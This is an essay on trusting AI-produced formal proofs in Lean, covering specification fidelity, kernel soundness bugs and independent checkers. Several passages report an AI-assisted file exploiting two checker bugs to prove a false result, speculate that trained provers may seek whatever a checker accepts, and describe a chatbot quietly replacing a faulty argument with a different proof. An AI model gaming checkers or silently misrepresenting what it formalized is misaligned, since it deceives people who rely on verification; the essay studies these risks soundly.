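The third premise has held up best. Richard Hill, who wrote statistical software, said in a 1979 letter that testing usually caught ordinary bugs, and that the expensive errors were in specifications that didn't match what users needed. Joshua Turner, who worked for an insurance company, added that a formal specification is really another program. A verifier can show that a program and its specification agree, but both may be wrong.

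Maurer responded by dividing correctness into two kinds. *Program correctness*, which a proof can establish, means that the program meets the specification. *Specification correctness* means that the specification is what the users wanted, which people have to judge informally. Nobody in the debate has found a way to avoid that informal judgment. In *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019), Lipton looked back on the paper with mixed feelings but still asked, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" A reader responded by describing the CompCert results, which prompted a follow-up post, *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). The results are good evidence that proofs prevent bugs, but Lipton's question remains open, since two of CompCert's bugs came from an incomplete description of a processor.

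But the premise overstates the problem by treating specifications in general as if they were as complicated as programs. Turner makes the same mistake in claiming that a specification is another program. A specification can describe a result without describing how to get it. "The output contains the same numbers as the input, in increasing order" covers every sorting program, however clever. Likewise, a skeptic about the four color theorem has to read only Gonthier's definitions, not the rest of the formal proof. A railroad payroll may have no short specification, because the specification would have to include all 3,000 pay rates. The premise is therefore strong for business software and weak for much of pure mathematics, where people have often known for decades exactly what they want to prove. As the philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988, a proof about a program also can't guarantee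 how a physical machine will behave, a difficulty that pure mathematics doesn't have.

Lipton's other concern in 2019 was explanation. When Maryna Viazovska solved the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions, several people understood her proof within days, and within a week she and four others had adapted it to 24 dimensions. Lipton thinks a great proof helps people understand and extend a result in this way, which a certificate of correctness doesn't do.

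### When formal proofs become cheap

Much of the 1979 argument concerned the time and expense of verification. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that no sensible person would spend years verifying a program that might change the next day, and Maurer agreed that verification was "hideously expensive." Formal proof still took a lot of work in 2009, when Asperti and colleagues cited estimates of a week to formalize one page of a mathematics textbook and 140 years to formalize the standard undergraduate curriculum. At a page a week, one person would finish less than two pages in the 11 days that the AI system took to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The computing may have cost a great deal, but the human labor of writing formal proofs is clearly no longer the obstacle it was.

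Proofs that are easy to produce also weaken the objection that programs change. De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to think that a verification would still hold after even a one-line change to the program. Maurer replied that most of the old proof would still apply, because the unchanged parts would keep their own proofs. Their disagreement matters much less if an AI system can write a new proof overnight.

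Reading specifications doesn't get easier in the same way. Someone still has to decide whether a formal statement means what it should, and this takes longer if the AI system has introduced its own definitions. When proofs are easier to produce, each statement may even get less human attention. Hales's team spent 20 work-years on the Kepler conjecture, and in that time many people had to think carefully about its definitions. An AI system can produce a formal proof without anyone looking closely at the statement.

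De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that a proof that a program meets its specification is useful only if the two come from independent sources, because a programmer who gets stuck may adjust one to fit the other. An AI system that writes both the statement and the proof could do the same.

### Scrutiny of the checker, the library and the statement

The social process and the machine check need not compete, because they can answer different questions. A good checker is better than a crowd of readers at determining whether each step follows from the earlier ones, so there is little reason to keep using readers for that. People are still needed to decide whether the checker works and whether the statement being proved is the right one. Asperti and colleagues expected formal verification to support collaboration in this way. They proposed that a computer certify that a statement is true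 while mathematicians look for an explanation of why, and they wanted many people to build a shared library, somewhat like Wikipedia.

De Millo and colleagues had come close to this idea. The 1977 version ends its introduction with the hope that social mechanisms could make verification more like real mathematics. The 1979 version recommends building general tools that many programs share, so that "a wider and wider community" examines them. The kernel of a proof assistant is this kind of tool. It is short enough to read, and everyone who uses the proof assistant relies on it. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem may have no readers, but it can still benefit from the attention people have given the kernel.

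A library such as Mathlib gets similar attention. If its definition of a prime number allowed 1 to be prime, someone would soon fail to prove that every whole number above 1 has only one factorization into primes, because 6 would equal both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3. Mathlib's contributors have read, used, generalized and connected its contents, which covers most of the list from 1977.

The social process does the least to check the final statement of a new theorem. The Riemann hypothesis is an exception, because thousands of mathematicians already knew how it should be stated when people rushed to check its proof in November 2026. A theorem that an AI system has both invented and proved may depend on a definition that nobody has used in other work or tried to generalize, so a mistake in the definition has had few chances to be noticed. The only social check on such a theorem's statement may be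 a few people reading it carefully, and the kernel's acceptance of the proof doesn't show whether anyone has done so.

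## Whether the proof checker itself can be trusted

People have examined Lean's kernel far more closely than most of the proofs it checks, but in July 2026 it accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. An older version of a second checker, written by a different programmer in a different language, accepted it too. The premise that a checker accepts only valid proofs was therefore false for those versions of the two programs.

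### Two designs for a reliable checker

A proof assistant contains a lot of code that searches for proofs and fills in steps, and much of it has bugs. Two designs, both about half a century old, are meant to stop those bugs from producing false theorems.

One way to limit how much code must be trusted is a design Robin Milner developed for a system called LCF. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, describes it in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026). Milner invented a programming language, ML, that can let only a few functions, called the kernel, create theorems. For example, one function might take the theorems "if A then B" and "A" and return the theorem "B". A programmer can write a million lines of search code on top of these functions. That code may crash or run forever, but it can produce a theorem only by calling the kernel for each step. The system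 doesn't have to store the steps, because the kernel checks each one as it happens. HOL Light and Isabelle, which Hales's team used for the Kepler conjecture, follow this design.

The other design stores the whole proof. It goes back to Nicolaas de Bruijn's Automath, which *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026) dates to 1967. A proof assistant meets the *de Bruijn criterion* if it produces complete proof objects that a small, separately written program can check. Lean's proof term for the theorem about 8051 is one such object. The tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean* describes how users can pass proof objects to other systems for an independent check. This design suits proofs from an untrusted AI system, because a skeptic can check the exported file on a machine that never runs the prover's code.

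### What a check relies on

The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for a check to mean what it appears to mean. For a Lean proof it has at least five parts:

| Part | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Logic | The rules cannot prove a contradiction |
| Kernel | The program enforces those rules in every case |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the kernel's source code specifies |
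| Runtime | The supporting code for memory and large numbers works |
| Hardware | The processor and memory carry out the instructions |

Running a check on several machines takes care of most hardware faults. The other parts need more thought.

Lean's logic is a form of *type theory*. Every expression has a type, such as "number" or "list of numbers", and the rules forbid expressions whose parts don't fit together. Bertrand Russell introduced type theory after discovering in 1901 that forming sets without restriction leads to a contradiction. In the October 2026 post on Lean's reliability, Hales explains that type theory treats constructions like the one behind that contradiction as syntax errors. Hales finds some reassurance in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which translates ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, into a type theory of Lean's kind. The paper also translates a version of that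 type theory back into ZFC with extra axioms about very large infinite sets, so a contradiction in that version would also give a contradiction in a set theory that specialists have studied for decades.

Lean's own type theory differs in some details. In 2019 Mario Carneiro proved it consistent, assuming that a similar extension of ZFC is. But *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper on Carneiro's later proof checker, warns that this proof no longer directly applies, because the current version, Lean 4, changed the theory. One change added kernel support for *nested inductive types*, and the Collatz bug was in the code that handles them. *Lean4Lean* notes that nobody had reported a soundness bug in the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3.

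The compiler normally matters only because it translates the kernel, but some proofs rely on it more directly. In the proof about 8051, `by decide` makes the kernel do the arithmetic. An author can instead write `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and adds the result as an assumption. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) used this to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. It relied on a bug in a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a text. When the piece started at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gave the empty text, but the compiled code returned the entire text. Lean could therefore prove both that the piece was empty and that it wasn't, and anything follows from a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and the command that lists a theorem's assumptions showed the one `native_decide` had added. But someone who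 saw only Lean's blue checkmarks would have thought the proof was fine.

### The false disproof

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, the keyword that stands in for a missing proof. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that is never true. The same bug could have been used just as easily to prove the conjecture, so Kumar's proof gave no information about whether the conjecture is true. Lean's developers had a fix for the bug ready an hour after Gopinathan's report, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel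 Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

The definition of an *inductive* type lists the ways to build its members. A natural number, for example, is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. The definition is *nested* if it uses the new type inside another type, as in "a tree is a node with a list of smaller trees". Lean's kernel rewrites a nested definition to remove the nesting, making "list of trees" a separate new type, and then checks the rewritten version.

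Some types have a parameter that their contents never use. If a nested definition had an expression in that position, the rewriting dropped the expression, and the kernel never checked it. The kernel then accepted the original definition with the unchecked expression still in it. Type checking keeps contradictions out of Lean's logic, so one unchecked expression was enough to prove `False`.

The independent checker was *nanoda*, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but until about a week earlier it had an unrelated bug in how it checked *projections*. A projection takes one component out of a structured object, such as the first coordinate of a pair, and nanoda did not verify the name of the object's expected type. Kumar's file had a bad projection in the place that Lean's kernel skipped. Lean's kernel should have rejected that projection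 anywhere else, and nanoda should have rejected most other bad expressions in that place. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the kernel bug, because the part of Lean that processes what users type checks the missing expression before the kernel receives it. The file got around this check with a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs, but de Moura called this misguided because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. He is right, at least for the checkability standard, because a kernel that is sound only when other software filters its input isn't sound against a prover who can choose that input.

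### The bug hunt

According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), its developers had already fixed a different soundness bug on July 22, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the developers search the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, which found several more programming mistakes.

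Lean's bugs were not equally dangerous. The notes for version 4.33, dated August 10, 2026, classify five of the problems fixed by then as soundness bugs and a sixth as a possible one. Exploiting most of them required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, where it could already do harm in cruder ways. Only two, including the Collatz bug, could also let an invalid proof pass when someone exported it and rechecked it separately with Lean's own kernel. The developers made the kernel check the expression it had skipped and also made it stricter about nested definitions in general.

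De Moura published a second postmortem, on the wider bug hunt, on August 24. The September release notes for Lean 4.34 (2026) list three soundness issues that testers found by using AI to attack the kernel, along with several additional defensive checks.

These discoveries change how much trust the kernel's earlier record justifies. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls that people found very few soundness bugs over many years, then a short burst of them in 2026. The burst came because AI systems had become much better at finding the kind of rare error that, in Hoare's comparison, ordinary users seldom run into, not because the kernel had become worse.

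### How much a second checker helps

Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both checkers accept the same bad proof only one time in a million. Two programs for the same job often share mistakes, however, and even a modest overlap makes a large difference:

| Share of the first checker's failures that the second repeats | Bad proofs that pass both |
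|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent failures) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% (an exact copy) | 1 in 1,000 |

Carneiro's checker, *lean4lean*, had the same nested-type bug as Lean's kernel because its code for inductive types was a translation of the kernel's. For that bug, it belonged in the last row. Nanoda did much better because its author had implemented inductive types differently.

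Independence also isn't enough if someone searches for a bad proof that passes both checkers. If each bad proof has a one-in-a-million chance of passing two independent checkers, a prover that submits a million different ones has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A prover that can read the checkers' code can instead find a bug in each and build a file that exploits both, as Kumar's did. Failure rates are then of little use, because the outcome depends on whether the prover can find a bug in each checker before that checker's developers do. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the Collatz file, so keeping checkers current may help more than adding another one.

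It is unclear whether AI systems will attack checkers in this way without anyone asking them to. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not seen an agent do so, only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky. He would probably have heard of a clear case, but a successful exploit looks like a valid proof until someone rechecks it, and the training of these systems may reward whatever a checker accepts. People can look for past exploits by rechecking stored proofs with a checker that has none of these bugs, and one that Breitner developed later accepted all of Mathlib.

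### Why so much is in the kernel

Paulson drew a harsher lesson from the incident two days after Gopinathan's report, arguing that Lean's kernel does too much. It has inductive types built in, so a mistake in that part of the kernel can produce a contradiction. Paulson notes that Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, had soundness bugs of a similar origin. Isabelle and HOL Light instead construct inductive types outside the kernel from a few basic principles. This takes a lot of tedious work, but a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction because the small kernel still checks every step. He acknowledges that Isabelle, his own system, has had soundness bugs too, but thinks it has had far fewer than some other systems.

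Paulson also doubts that stored proofs are worth the memory they use. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel missed, and he compares carrying proof objects to towing a spare car that also doesn't work. Slides from Lean (2026) had presented the opposite view in June, that disagreements between independent kernels reveal bugs that neither kernel would reveal alone. But Lean's kernel and the version of nanoda that checked Kumar's file gave the same result.

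De Moura replies that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. He also reports that nanoda caught every kernel mistake found in the search with Selsam. This weakens Paulson's claim but doesn't fully refute it. Researchers found those mistakes by attacking the kernel and then learned that nanoda wasn't affected. This shows that nanoda would have caught a bad proof that relied on one of those mistakes, but not that it has caught one someone was about to believe.

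Paulson's case for a small kernel is more persuasive than his case against storing proofs. Several of the summer's repairs concerned inductive types, and Lean's developers have since moved partly in his direction. Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels, and in August Breitner released a tool that constructs every kind of inductive type in Lean from five basic ones, with proofs that the constructions behave correctly. Paulson's alternative doesn't require giving up proof objects, since a small kernel can produce them too. For proofs from an AI system, being able to recheck a file years later with better software seems well worth the memory that proof objects take up.

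### Checkers with proofs of their own

The developers' longer-term answer to bugs in checkers was to prove that a checker has none. In late July Breitner began instead with a checker that would justify each of its own steps. Whenever it simplified an expression, it would also produce a proof in set theory that the old and new expressions had the same meaning. This applied the idea behind certifying algorithms to a proof checker. The checker handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made it too slow for practical use. Breitner abandoned it, though it led to the tool for inductive types.

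The next checker, *con-leche*, has a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept. The AI model Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. The theorem is that any collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each type corresponds to a set, and each expression of that type to a member of the set. The type `False` corresponds to the empty set. A proof of `False` would have to correspond to a member of that set, which has none, so con-leche can't accept one. This rules out mistakes like the Collatz bug for every input, including inputs that a prover has chosen to cause trouble. On Mathlib, con-leche also executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

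If the set theory that con-leche's theorem relies on contained a contradiction, the theorem would guarantee nothing. The model follows Carneiro's, which uses ZFC and assumes, for each whole number n, that there are at least n *inaccessible cardinals*, infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist.

No proof in Lean can remove this kind of assumption. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Con-leche checks proofs in Lean's own logic, so an unconditional proof in Lean that it never accepts `False` would amount to Lean proving itself consistent. Mathematicians could prove the assumption in a stronger theory, but they would then have to assume that theory is consistent. An unconditional proof would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.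 Most mathematicians already rely on ZFC, and accepting the additional axioms requires only a little more trust.

Lean's official kernel, whose bugs prompted this work, checked the proof of con-leche's theorem. This is less circular than it looks, because a kernel bug would undermine the theorem only if the proof depended on it, and anyone can recheck the proof with nanoda. But Claude wrote the proof, so the concern that a prover may search for whatever a checker accepts applies here too. Readers also have to confirm that the theorem describes what con-leche does and that "has a model" means what it should. A kernel can't confirm either, so Breitner's supervision matters for both.

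The theorem also concerns con-leche's source code, not the machine code that runs. A bug in Lean's compiler, or in the library that handles large numbers, could still make con-leche accept a bad proof. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, *con-ron*, follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs use different compilers and runtimes, so de Moura considers it very unlikely that the same low-level bug affects both. But they share an algorithm, a consistency theorem and an assumption about set theory, and a mistake in any of those could make both accept a bad proof.

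By October 2026 Lean came with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command ran all of them on a project. De Moura expected the verification of lean4lean to be complete within months. The completed verification would be stronger evidence about the official kernel than con-leche's proof is, because lean4lean's code follows the official kernel's very closely. De Moura thinks an attempt to finish the verification would have exposed the Collatz bug.

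### A check that needs a borrowed machine

More checkers help only if people can run them, which was difficult with the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced on September 4, 2026. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The formal proof follows a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's argument and covers prime exponents from 17 upward, while an earlier formalization covers the smaller odd primes. Kevin Buzzard, who had a grant to formalize the theorem by a more modern route, was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was correct. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he says that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what AI systems can now formalize.

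Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. He put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it couldn't damage other files, tried to compile it and quickly ran out of memory. Xena recounts that he told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the work until he saw it compile, and that the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled on that machine and passed comparator, a tool that checks whether code proves a given statement. The proof has about five times as many lines as Mathlib but took nearly 20 times as long to compile.

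Compiling includes much more than the kernel's work, so rechecking an exported proof can be far quicker. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that Nanoda needed just under 28 minutes to check the 17-million-line proof. But producing the export still requires compiling the code, and proofs are still growing. One project already exceeds 50 million lines, and members of the Lean community have proposed libraries of more than a billion. De Moura says the current way of running external checkers won't scale to projects that large. Lean's developers are working on more compact export files and ways to check only the parts that have changed.

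A verifier that needs 500 gigabytes of memory is still weak by the checkability standard, because it couldn't have found the proof. It is not cheap, though, and in Buzzard's case Anthropic, the prover's own company, supplied the computer. There is no sign that Anthropic interfered with the check, but a dishonest prover that controlled the machine could have made it report anything. For proofs of this size, someone other than the prover therefore has to be able to afford the check.

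## Whether the checked statement is the one that was meant

If a proof passes several checkers on a machine that its prover doesn't control, people have good reason to believe the formal statement. The fidelity premise is the further claim that this statement matches what they wanted to know. For some of the largest formal proofs of 2026, it is unclear whether anyone has checked this match.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

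Fermat's Last Theorem takes two lines to state in Lean, and it is easy to get them wrong. In the Xena post, Buzzard gives a version much like this one:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The first line introduces a statement (`Prop` is short for "proposition") and gives it a name. The second line means that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, the two sides are equal, so the statement is false. It also fails whenever a is 0 and b equals c. The correction is to require positive numbers:

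```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean accepts both definitions, because a false statement is still meaningful. But it won't accept a proof of the first version, so anyone who tried to write one would probably discover the mistake. The mistake would do more harm to someone looking for a counterexample, because Lean would accept a "disproof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that used only zeros.

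Mistakes that make a statement too weak are harder to catch than mistakes that make it too strong, because trying to prove the statement won't reveal them. Suppose the author writes that the equation has no positive solutions for *some* n of at least 3, when the theorem is about *every* such n. This version is true, and Fermat proved it by settling the case n = 4. A prover could submit Fermat's argument, and Lean would rightly accept it.

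### Statements that run to thousands of lines

A mathematician who knows Lean can check those two lines at a glance, because Mathlib already defines everything in them. Other theorems need definitions that Mathlib lacks. Buzzard's post describes a formalization of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations, that needs over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib just to state the conjecture.

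The classification of finite simple groups has a similar problem. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom announced a complete Lean proof of the classification, whose original proof no single person has checked. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of code. They also had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they found an issue in a published argument for this theorem and used a different route. This roughly matches Aschbacher's 2005 prediction that the proof would contain errors but that people could repair them.

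The theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a certain list: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, sixteen families of Lie type and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. To state it in Lean, someone has to define everything on the list. According to Xena, the statement that Axiom's system proved is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, where the relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines. At a minute a line, a person could read them in about 93 hours, whereas the whole 43.1 million lines would take 82 years without a break. But as of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

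People had earlier planned to write this statement themselves. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) presented a Lean version without a proof. In *The state of finite simple groups* (Wu, 2024), a discussion among Lean users, Wu asked how far the community had got, and Johan Commelin replied that they should still write the statement by hand even if AI did the proofs.

Buzzard says the strongest evidence by far that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is strong evidence against one kind of mistake, a group missing from the statement's list of finite simple groups. Suppose a typing error turned the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, into the definition of some other group. The real Monster would then be missing from the list. Because the Monster is a finite simple group, the claim that every finite simple group is on the list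 would be false, and a sound checker would not accept a proof of it.

The proof is much weaker evidence that everything on the list belongs there. If one of the definitions were loose enough to cover every finite simple group, the theorem would be true and almost trivial. That is unlikely, since the AI agents would presumably have found the shortcut and not needed 43 million lines. But a few spurious groups on the list would not have prevented the proof. To rule them out, someone has to prove the converse, that every group on the list is finite and simple. Commelin suggested proving the groups simple as a warm-up for the main theorem, and Wu added that someone should prove them finite too.

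The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture has even less support, because it came without a proof. If an AI system proved that statement, people would have to ask whether the system had settled the conjecture or found a mistake in the statement's 10,000 lines.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A more basic mismatch occurs when the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. Xena reports this for around 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October 2026 release.

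One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper rather than the conjecture, though Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement in itself. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting on Mastodon, believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap. Voevodsky and Kapranov published their false theorem on that subject, so a missing formal statement is particularly unfortunate there.

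OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main theorem of every paper. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalizations were incomplete. He has no particular reason to expect problems in the rest, but people had not yet systematically compared the formal statements with the papers.

The three papers that OpenAI withdrew for a sign error had no Lean code. A kernel catches this kind of error, but the withdrawals are only slight evidence in favor of formal proof. About 55% of the 722 papers had no Lean code, so there is about a one in six chance that three papers picked at random would all lack it. The three may also have shared one mistake, in which case they count as a single event.

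### Proving a statement and translating a text

*Autoformalization* is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, distinguish two tasks that go by this name. In the first, people already have a correct formal statement, and the AI system must produce any proof of it that Lean accepts, perhaps guided by a written proof. Success at this task does not show that the written proof is correct. In the second, the system must translate a whole text so that each definition, statement and argument keeps its meaning.

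They demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The correct one is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the argument as a Lean proof, the chatbot returned one that used the correct factorization. Lean accepted it, and a user who looked only at that verdict might have concluded that the faulty proof was correct.

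A helpful colleague might have done the same as the chatbot, but would probably have mentioned the mistake. In general, a system that revises its Lean code until it passes has a strong incentive to abandon a written argument that doesn't work. The more capable the system is, the weaker the evidence its success provides about the original argument.

### The Navier-Stokes mismatch

The same thing can happen on a much larger scale. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that solutions can "blow up", meaning that a flow can start smooth and later stop being smooth. Quanta Magazine reported that a formal check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the online collection of Lean code, describes its contents as formalizations of the results in OpenAI's papers.

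Bastounis and colleagues compared the Lean code with the written proof and described two places where they differ. One is Lemma 8.6, which bounds a function and its derivatives using bounds on the derivatives of another function. To bound derivatives up to order m, the written lemma needs bounds on the other function's derivatives up to order m + 4, while the closest Lean theorem needs them up to order m + 5. The Lean theorem is weaker because it assumes more. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by writing both versions as formal types, but it relies on Bastounis and colleagues' description of the code, so it isn't independent evidence.

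The second difference is in a bound involving the fluid's pressure, used to argue that two solutions must be the same. The written bound depends on the size of the difference between the solutions' velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference changes from place to place, and its proof uses other inequalities. Bastounis and colleagues found the two bounds hard to compare, and they do not suggest that the differences they describe are the only ones.

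The mismatch doesn't affect the theorem that Lean checked, because the kernel works only on the formal proof. But it does mean that readers can't believe the paper on the grounds that a machine has checked its steps. Anyone who wants to use the written version of Lemma 8.6 in other work has to check it in the ordinary way. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

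They warn in their abstract that a check of this kind may offer no confidence in the original argument, which seems too strong for this case. A written proof of a false theorem must contain an error, and the Lean proof is good evidence that this theorem is true. The function in Lemma 8.6 also has derivatives of every order, so assuming one more of them probably doesn't change the final result. But the Lean proof doesn't directly support the steps where the written proof differs from it, and someone has to find those steps by hand, which is slow.

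This matters more as researchers begin to publish formal proofs before explaining them. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, describes Lean's role in the Navier-Stokes papers as a time-stamp, a way to claim a theorem before writing it up in an explainable form. Readers may then assume that the check also covers the later explanation.

A formal statement can also match the official wording of a problem without answering the question people cared about. The Lean theorem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI says it matches two of the alternatives in the official prize problem. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the result seems eligible for the million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole. Comparing the Lean code with the prize rules can't settle whether the official problem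 was the right one to pose.

### A limit on perfect translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines N as the smallest natural number n for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This remark has no meaning if N does not exist, even though it looks trivial. For example, if the equation is x + y = n, then every n has a solution, such as x = n and y = 0, so there is no such number as N.

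An AI system could still produce a translation that Lean accepts. Mathlib has a function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. If the translation uses this function, N is 0, r is 1, and the remark becomes the true statement that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1. The translation has then given a value to something undefined in the text.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always tell whether N exists once the equations have nine or more unknowns. Their proof builds on work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a general method of deciding whether such equations have solutions. Even a program given perfect answers about which other programs eventually stop could not always tell. A system that either translated each text faithfully or correctly reported that no faithful translation exists would have to tell whether N exists in every case,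 so nobody can build one.

The theorem still allows for a cautious translator that avoids this mistake by demanding a proof that N exists before using it. Such a translator would have to give up on some passages that make sense, so it would sacrifice completeness but not soundness. The theorem also doesn't explain the Navier-Stokes mismatches, which arose because the test of success was whether Lean accepted a proof of the final theorem. People can choose a stricter test.

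Attempts at the second task have so far failed for more ordinary reasons. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 checked declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users' responses. Meta had reported a 56% success rate for the statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single statement there without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in the algebraic geometry book the system had proved exactly the results already in Mathlib. These complaints concern particular books and are not an audit of all 26. They are still worrying because the project had checked its translations for faithfulness, mostly by asking other AI systems.

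Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a more checkable attempt, a translation of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry into about 16 million lines of Lean. Each declaration has a tag that links it to the passage it translates. The tags let a reader compare the two, though they don't show that the translation is faithful. Being able to compare them is especially useful in a shared library, where later authors may build on a wrong definition for years. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as quickly as possible, because they think that doing so would more likely than not cause lasting damage.

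### What comparator can check

The developers of Lean have automated one part of the job with a tool called *comparator*. It takes two files, as Lean's *Comparator* explains. The Challenge file contains the theorem to be proved, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and must come from a trustworthy source. The prover supplies the Solution file, which contains the same theorem with a proof. For the theorem about 8051, the two files would differ only in the last line, where the Solution has 83 and 97.

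Comparator first compiles each file in a sandbox, because a malicious Solution might otherwise alter the Challenge. It then compares the two statements, including every definition they depend on. A prover who dropped the condition 1 < a, or kept the wording but changed the meaning of "<", would fail this step. Comparator also rejects any assumption that isn't on an approved list, and `sorry` isn't on it. Finally, it passes the proof to Lean's kernel and, optionally, to nanoda.

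All of this shows that the prover proved the theorem in the Challenge file, but not that this theorem is the right one. OpenAI's code for the Lech paper includes such a file, but its main theorem is Corollary 5.4. Comparator can confirm a proof of the corollary but can't detect that the conjecture is missing.

Some challenges also leave a definition for the prover to fill in. Suppose a challenge asks for a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when a statement S is true, and lets the prover choose S. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a prover can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. According to Lean's documentation, solutions of this type therefore always need a further check, possibly by a person.

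Comparator gives the strongest assurance when someone other than the prover writes the Challenge file. Rute (2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, calls this ideal but also recommends extracting a Challenge file from a finished proof, because readers can then inspect the statement easily. That helps, but it gives up the independence between specification and proof that De Millo and colleagues asked for. Two people who replied to Rute, one who used AI on Erdős problems and another from the team behind the AI system Seed-Prover, had not used Comparator for their results. Lean runs a public leaderboard that follows the stricter arrangement. Reviewers approve each problem before anyone submits a solution, and the problem must be one that can be stated mostly in Mathlib's terms, with perhaps a page of extra definitions.

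### Whether reading the statement is a job for a weak verifier

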